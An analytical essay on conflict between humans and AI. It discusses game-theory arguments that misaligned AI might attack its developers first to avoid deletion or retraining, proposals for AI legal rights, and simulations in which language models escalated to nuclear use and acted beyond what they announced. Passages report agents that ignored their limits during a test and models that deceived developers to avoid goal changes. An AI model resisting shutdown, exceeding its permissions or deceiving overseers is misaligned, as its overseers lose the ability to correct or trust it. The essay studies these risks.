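The AI systems at Hugging Face were doing a task that people had given them. Future systems may pursue their own goals over long periods, and some writers ask whether such systems would themselves be a party to a conflict, with reasons to attack first.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that some AI systems would have reason to move first against their developers. They consider systems of roughly human ability that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people do not want. A company will want to delete or retrain such a system, because a model that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth less than one that shares 80 per cent. The system is the company's property, so the law will support the company if the system resists. The system cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted or retrained,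 so it has a reason to disable the people who could do this. It may have to disable the police and the government as well as the company, since they would take the company's side.

Their model has two players, humans and AI. Higher numbers are better.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

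This is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each they would have got if neither had attacked.

Unlike the peaceful sides in the first-strike game, the AI and its owner would each attack even an opponent that it knew to be harmless. Threatening the AI with legal punishment does not help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A first-move norm would also have no effect unless the payoffs changed.

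Salib and Goldstein concede that the true payoffs might differ and that the relationship might instead resemble a game in which trust is enough. They choose the harder case partly because it needs the strongest remedy. They also cite tests in which existing models deceived their developers or acted to avoid having their goals changed. The Hugging Face attack adds little support for this part of the theory, because the agents ignored their limits to do well on a test, and the published explanations do not include fear of being shut down.

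### Trade as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would make them less dangerous only with luck. Suppose that humans can still make the AI work for them, but the law leaves it with a payoff of 1,500 and them with 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so both prefer peace. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AI would also doubt the promise not to delete it, because humans could gain by breaking it.

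Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach, but a court could enforce a contract for one vaccine. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking.

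Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This understates the effect of discounting. If each exchange has a probability *d* of being the last, the expected total from trading is 3/*d*, which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. At one exchange a day, a 20 per cent chance each year that trade would end would make attacking as attractive as trading. They expect billions of contracts, which would make the condition easy to meet, but only while both sides expect to go on needing each other. They accept that the result fails if the players know in advance which exchange will be the last.

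Trade also does not remove the fear of being attacked. If continued trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should still attack first when it is more than 83 per cent sure that the other is about to attack. If trade is worth only 5,500, that threshold falls to 33 per cent. Trade turns a conflict that no amount of trust could prevent into one much like Schelling's problem of the homeowner and the burglar, where a first-move norm can help. Salib and Goldstein similarly suggest that legal rights could signal which choice humans intend to make.

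Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Trade also went with fewer strikes in a laboratory game with rockets. These results are encouraging, but all the participants were human, and none of the players could hope to become a thousand times more capable than the others.

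An AI that owns property could buy weapons, or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also punish violations according to how much these helped the AI escape control, since the immediate harm might be zero. They argue that granting the other rights is still worth the risk, because conflict is practically certain without them and, at worst, they would only delay it. This argument holds only if the payoffs they assume are right. If humans and AI would have kept the peace anyway, the same rights could make a later conflict more dangerous.

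### How a bargain could fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein starts from the premise that war destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should always be better for both. He then asks why they might fail to agree on one.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. If both sides agree that their chances are even, each expects 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so a deal could leave both better off. But if each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI, because researchers struggle to measure what a model can do or to see how it reasons, and nobody has fought a war of this kind before.

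His second cause is the commitment problem. More data and computing power can suddenly give an AI new abilities, and an AI might also improve itself, so humans could be in the position of a declining state.

The third cause is new. Many of Schelling's conspicuous thresholds depend on the two sides being alike. Two states can spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it is unclear what humans could offer to spare in return. Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems some territory might help. He also proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, designing systems that analyse information as people do, and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. The last proposal goes further than his article with Salib, which makes no strong prediction about whether political rights for AI systems would make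 people safer.

A war of this kind would not need an AI government. Goldstein thinks AI systems could begin with labour strikes against the companies that employ them, or fight a loosely organised civil war. Under a first-move norm, a labour strike by AI workers would not justify force, although it might alarm people enough to want to use it.

A reader commenting on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a forum post introducing the paper, objects that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that a vastly superior AI would be more like a disaster than a rival. Goldstein partly agrees, since he limits his analysis to systems of roughly human power and compares the extreme case to people stepping on anthills. A first-move norm would be of little use in that case, because there might be nobody left to respond after such a system had acted.

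### When people have nothing to trade

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade can continue long after AI surpasses people at every task. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant 300 dollars to do it, because she can earn 500 dollars in that time. A very capable AI might likewise leave less valuable work to people. But they admit that the argument fails if people need some resource, such as energy, that the AI could put to better use.

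In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how long trade can protect people. Suppose an AI that does not care about people could achieve 70 per cent as much without them as with their full cooperation. It will give up at most 30 per cent of all resources for that cooperation. Suppose also that AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If their work for the AI can also be sustained on less than 30 per cent, a deal can benefit both sides.

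As the AI becomes more independent, the largest share of output it would agree to give people shrinks. Once it can do 90 per cent as well alone, it would no longer agree to give them a tenth. This result depends on how much the AI needs people, not on its ability. People can still get a tenth from an AI that does not need them at all if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it would produce. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI's output grows.

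Mohseni also shows that peace would not guarantee people a good outcome. What a weaker party gets from a bargain depends on how it would fare if bargaining failed, and it could fare much worse than it did before the AI existed. People might therefore accept a poor settlement even though neither side had used force or broken a first-move norm. Mohseni concludes that trade cannot replace alignment in the long run. Matthew Barnett, whom he cites for the opposing view, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

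### Whether an AI system can be a party

In these models, "the AI" is a single player that can make a promise and later keep it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes that AI systems commit to reporting on their own conduct, and it treats the capacity to make and keep promises as essential to that proposal. It suggests that a system might keep its commitments more reliably the more it saw itself as the kind of being that keeps them, though this is a hope about how such systems might develop.

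Copying makes promises harder to enforce. If one copy signs a contract and another breaks it, a court has to decide whether they are the same party. Salib and Goldstein would treat copies with identical goals that can coordinate as a single actor. That rule could be awkward to apply to the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test, which could communicate, though only about 700 joined the attack. Denying AI systems a right to reproduce would not physically prevent copying, and a fine would have little effect on a copy running on a computer that the court cannot find.

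A developer can also alter a system after making it a promise. Retraining might leave a system with the same name but different goals, so that it no longer values what it was promised. To prevent this, *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and of the computers it needs to exist. The paper predicts that other AI systems would help suppress any that rebelled. Such ownership would remove one motive for attacking people but make it much harder to stop a system that had gone wrong for another reason, as OpenAI's agents did.

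It is not always good for an AI to be able to bind itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a beneficial example, a system that reliably erases private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. But it warns that the ability to make binding commitments could also enable extortion and make it impossible to back down in a crisis. A program that was certain to retaliate might deter an attack, but it would also retaliate after a false alarm.

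The simplest objection is that switching off a program is not a use of force against anyone. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as attacks because either could stop the AI from achieving its goals. That definition of force is far too broad. Combined with a first-move norm, it would have forbidden OpenAI to stop its agents until they had visibly harmed someone. A developer that stops its own software injures nobody, at least if the software has no welfare, and can keep a copy to restart later. The norm therefore gives people no reason to wait before stopping the software.

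This settles what people may do, but not how an AI would respond. A system whose goal was to finish its task would have the same reason to resist a shutdown whether or not anyone called it an attack. Developers can reduce that danger if they can stop a system before it is able to resist, which requires noticing the warning signs in time. OpenAI had several weeks of such signs before July 2026.

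## AI advice in decisions to escalate

An AI system can push a government toward war without attacking anyone itself, by reporting that someone else has attacked or is about to. If the system predicts an attack, a first-move norm requires the government to wait, however high the predicted probability. But if the system reports that an attack has already happened, the norm permits force, and a mistaken report could lead the government to attack a rival that has not attacked.

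Armed forces already use AI systems. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) describes media reports that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. Evidence about how AI advice might affect a crisis comes mainly from simulations, and from a near miss during the 2026 war with Iran.

### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted the options from Kahn's escalation ladder and ranked them on a scale that went up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the numbers.

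In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced what it intended to do, but it could then do something else. Payne added accidents, in which the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
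| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Did what it had announced | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Won games without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Won games with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games, all but one. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The figure may overstate how often a weapon exploded, because it seems to count every action at or above tactical use on the escalation ladder, and one of the higher steps is only a threat. Even so, the models were far readier to use nuclear weapons than real governments have been since 1945.

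All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe step that an accident turned into all-out war.

In the games, rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

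Gemini went further than it had announced at every level of escalation. Claude did what it had said 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels. Its rivals could see this record and still failed to adjust. A state that judged an adversary by its honesty over minor matters could make the same mistake.

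GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on the 1,000-point scale was 900 in those games and 175 in games without one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of the others. In one game it held back for eighteen turns, then launched a nuclear campaign in the nineteenth, just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

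Payne concedes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from the story's. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included a struggle for a regime's survival. A cleaner test would give the models the same crisis with and without a time limit.

### What a frightening prompt can show

First Strike Fear, one of the deadline scenarios, resembles Schelling's problem of the homeowner and the burglar because a leader who hesitates may be destroyed. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, reasoned on the fourth turn that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a coming attack, and it de-escalated.

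A prompt that equates hesitation with destruction implies a high *p*, the probability of an attack, and a high *D*, the extra loss from waiting. A player that accepts both values should strike, so a model that recommends striking may only be reasoning correctly from the prompt. The result cannot show how often the model would recommend a first strike if it had to estimate the danger from ordinary intelligence reports.

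The same problem affects Payne's scenarios about rising and declining powers. Models in all of these games reasoned about acting before the balance shifted, which Payne counts as strong support for theories of preventive war. But the scenario they were given included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

Such prompts are still worth testing because frightened people will write the questions in a real crisis. An official might ask an AI adviser how to respond to an imminent attack when nobody has established that an attack is imminent. A good adviser would challenge the premise, as Claude partly did in First Strike Fear. Claude and Gemini responded very differently to the same alarming story, so a government would need to test the particular model it planned to use.

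Earlier research suggests that alarming prompts only partly explain why models escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries. The models tended to build up arms and sometimes escalated suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

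These are all older models, and Payne's three differed so much that it would be unwise to assume newer ones behave like any of them. The models in Payne's games also made the final decisions, and the games rewarded them for winning territory. An adviser only makes recommendations, to someone who will live with the consequences. That person may reject a reckless suggestion but is less likely to notice a false statement of fact.

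### Human players and a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that the Washington research institute held in early 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played a country whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. The players did not know that the organisers had scripted the rival to escalate in each of three rounds. Only one of the two groups knew how advanced the rival's military AI was.

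In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and nobody relied on military measures alone. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises escalate.

That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. No player had to decide whether to believe an AI system's warning. The experiment had 29 players, so it could also have missed a fairly large difference. CSIS itself suggests that the danger probably comes more from how people interact with algorithms during a crisis, which the games did not test.

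The players' discussions are more useful. Both groups wanted more reconnaissance. The group that knew about the rival's AI wanted early warning of military deployments, but recognised that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake the reconnaissance for deliberate escalation. The other group wanted to find out whether the rival was using AI that might misread the group's intentions. It also wanted more diplomatic contact, partly because it did not know what the rival's AI could do. A government that waits for a hostile act may therefore need to explain its reconnaissance to the rival, since the rival may be using software to interpret it.

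### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN that September, revealed the error. The article relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and the many other outlets that carried the story relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm it.

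The Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a ship, including intercepted signals and details of its cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

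Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called the boarding off. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. But an armed boarding can go wrong if someone on either side opens fire, and the two countries have communicated poorly in past crises.

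Nobody outside the government knows what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A doubtful answer looks like something to check when it is on a chatbot's screen, but in a standard report it looks already checked.

### The check that stopped the boarding

People caught the chatbot's error by going back to the underlying evidence. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while other accounts mention only officials. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that no information is available on what checks the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is therefore unclear whether a rule required the late review or someone happened to be suspicious.

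Human control alone did not prevent the error. An analyst chose to send the report and officers chose to prepare the boarding, so their decisions would have met a requirement like those Sisson and Jiang propose, that humans make the crucial decisions. The analyst and officers needed to see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

Suppose one ship in a thousand carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 90 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 ships, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings would be true. A second officer who reads only the finished report cannot raise that share. Suppose instead that the officer compares each warning with the original documents, and this check passes 90 per cent of true warnings and 10 per cent of false ones. About 45 per cent of the remaining warnings would then be true,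 which is still a poor basis for boarding a ship.

People may also check AI output less as they get used to it. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people using language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on results they knew were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and that officials said there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

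### How far a visible act would have helped

A first-move norm would have ruled out a forcible boarding even if the report had been true, because carrying nuclear components is not an attack. The norm would therefore have protected both countries from the chatbot's error without anyone having to find it.

CNN did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If it was heading for Iran, American lawyers might have defended the boarding as part of the existing war with Iran, because a state at war may search neutral merchant ships for military cargo bound for its enemy. But China was not fighting the United States and would probably have seen the boarding as a first move.

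If the report had been right, following the norm might have let the components reach a weapons programme. The United States could still have followed the ship, questioned Beijing or asked for an inspection at the next port. It did something similar in 1993, when American intelligence wrongly believed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US forces shadowed the ship for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. The search humiliated China and embarrassed the United States, but nobody had to storm the ship. The episode also shows that analysts can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

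The norm gives less protection when an AI system reports that an attack has already happened. If a chatbot had reported that the Chinese ship had fired on an American one, the same officers could have believed that the norm permitted them to respond. They could have checked the report with the American crew. But an AI monitor may be the only system to detect an intrusion into a computer network, and people may need days to confirm what it detected in seconds.

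The requirement that a hostile act be visible should mean that people can confirm the act without relying on the system that raised the alarm. A blackout meets this test because anyone can see that the lights are off, though the cause may still be an accident. An AI system's claim that an intruder has secretly altered missile software does not meet it until engineers have examined the software.

Images are not sufficient evidence either. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the command where the analyst worked, warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A forged video could make a fake missile strike seem more visible than a real cyberattack. A guilty government could also dismiss genuine footage as fake. Evidence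 from physical inspections, or from sensors that different organisations control, would be harder to forge and to dismiss.

### Whether better analysis makes waiting safer

AI might also prevent mistakes of this kind. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing, and a program that pointed this out might have stopped them. CSIS argues that warnings about AI and escalation often overlook this benefit, since governments that know more about each other have less reason to assume the worst. It also expects algorithms trained on past data to be slow to predict war, because wars are rare.

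That tendency would reduce false alarms but could cause a system to miss a real attack. In Payne's games, models several times identified the danger of a nuclear strike but still predicted restraint because their opponent had held back before.

Earlier warning could also make waiting safer. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. Four months is long enough to move aircraft, strengthen networks and warn allies, all of which a first-move norm allows. However, one successful forecast does not show how often the system predicts wars that never happen.

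Better forecasts would also weaken the main argument for a fixed rule, which is that governments estimate *p* badly. If events that a system rated 80 per cent likely happened 80 per cent of the time, a government given that estimate could use the earlier formula and strike first whenever a mistaken strike would do less than four times as much harm as a mistaken delay. But governments have few chances to test forecasts of war. A system whose warnings were right only 60 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Until a system has a much longer record, its forecasts give a government little reason to abandon the fixed rule.

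A more cautious use of AI is to require both the system and independent analysts to detect an attack before the government responds. Suppose each detects 90 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases without one. If their errors are unrelated, both will detect 81 per cent of real attacks, and both will raise a false alarm in only 0.25 per cent of cases without one. If the analysts adopt the system's answer, the false alarm rate returns to 5 per cent, twenty times as high. Requiring both to detect an attack also misses more real attacks than relying on either alone, so it suits decisions to retaliate better than decisions to block an intruder.

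Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on how they use the hours it saves. Officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. If AI halved the number of false alarms per ship examined but let analysts examine ten times as many ships, they would raise five times as many false alarms and have less time to check each one.

A government could instead set a minimum time for reviewing the evidence when no attack is under way. The Chinese ship could hardly have disappeared within a day, which would have been enough time to compare the report with the manifest. A warning of incoming missiles leaves only minutes, as it did for Petrov, which is too little time for a thorough review. In that case, a government can safely wait for confirmation only if enough of its forces and its means of commanding them would survive a real attack.
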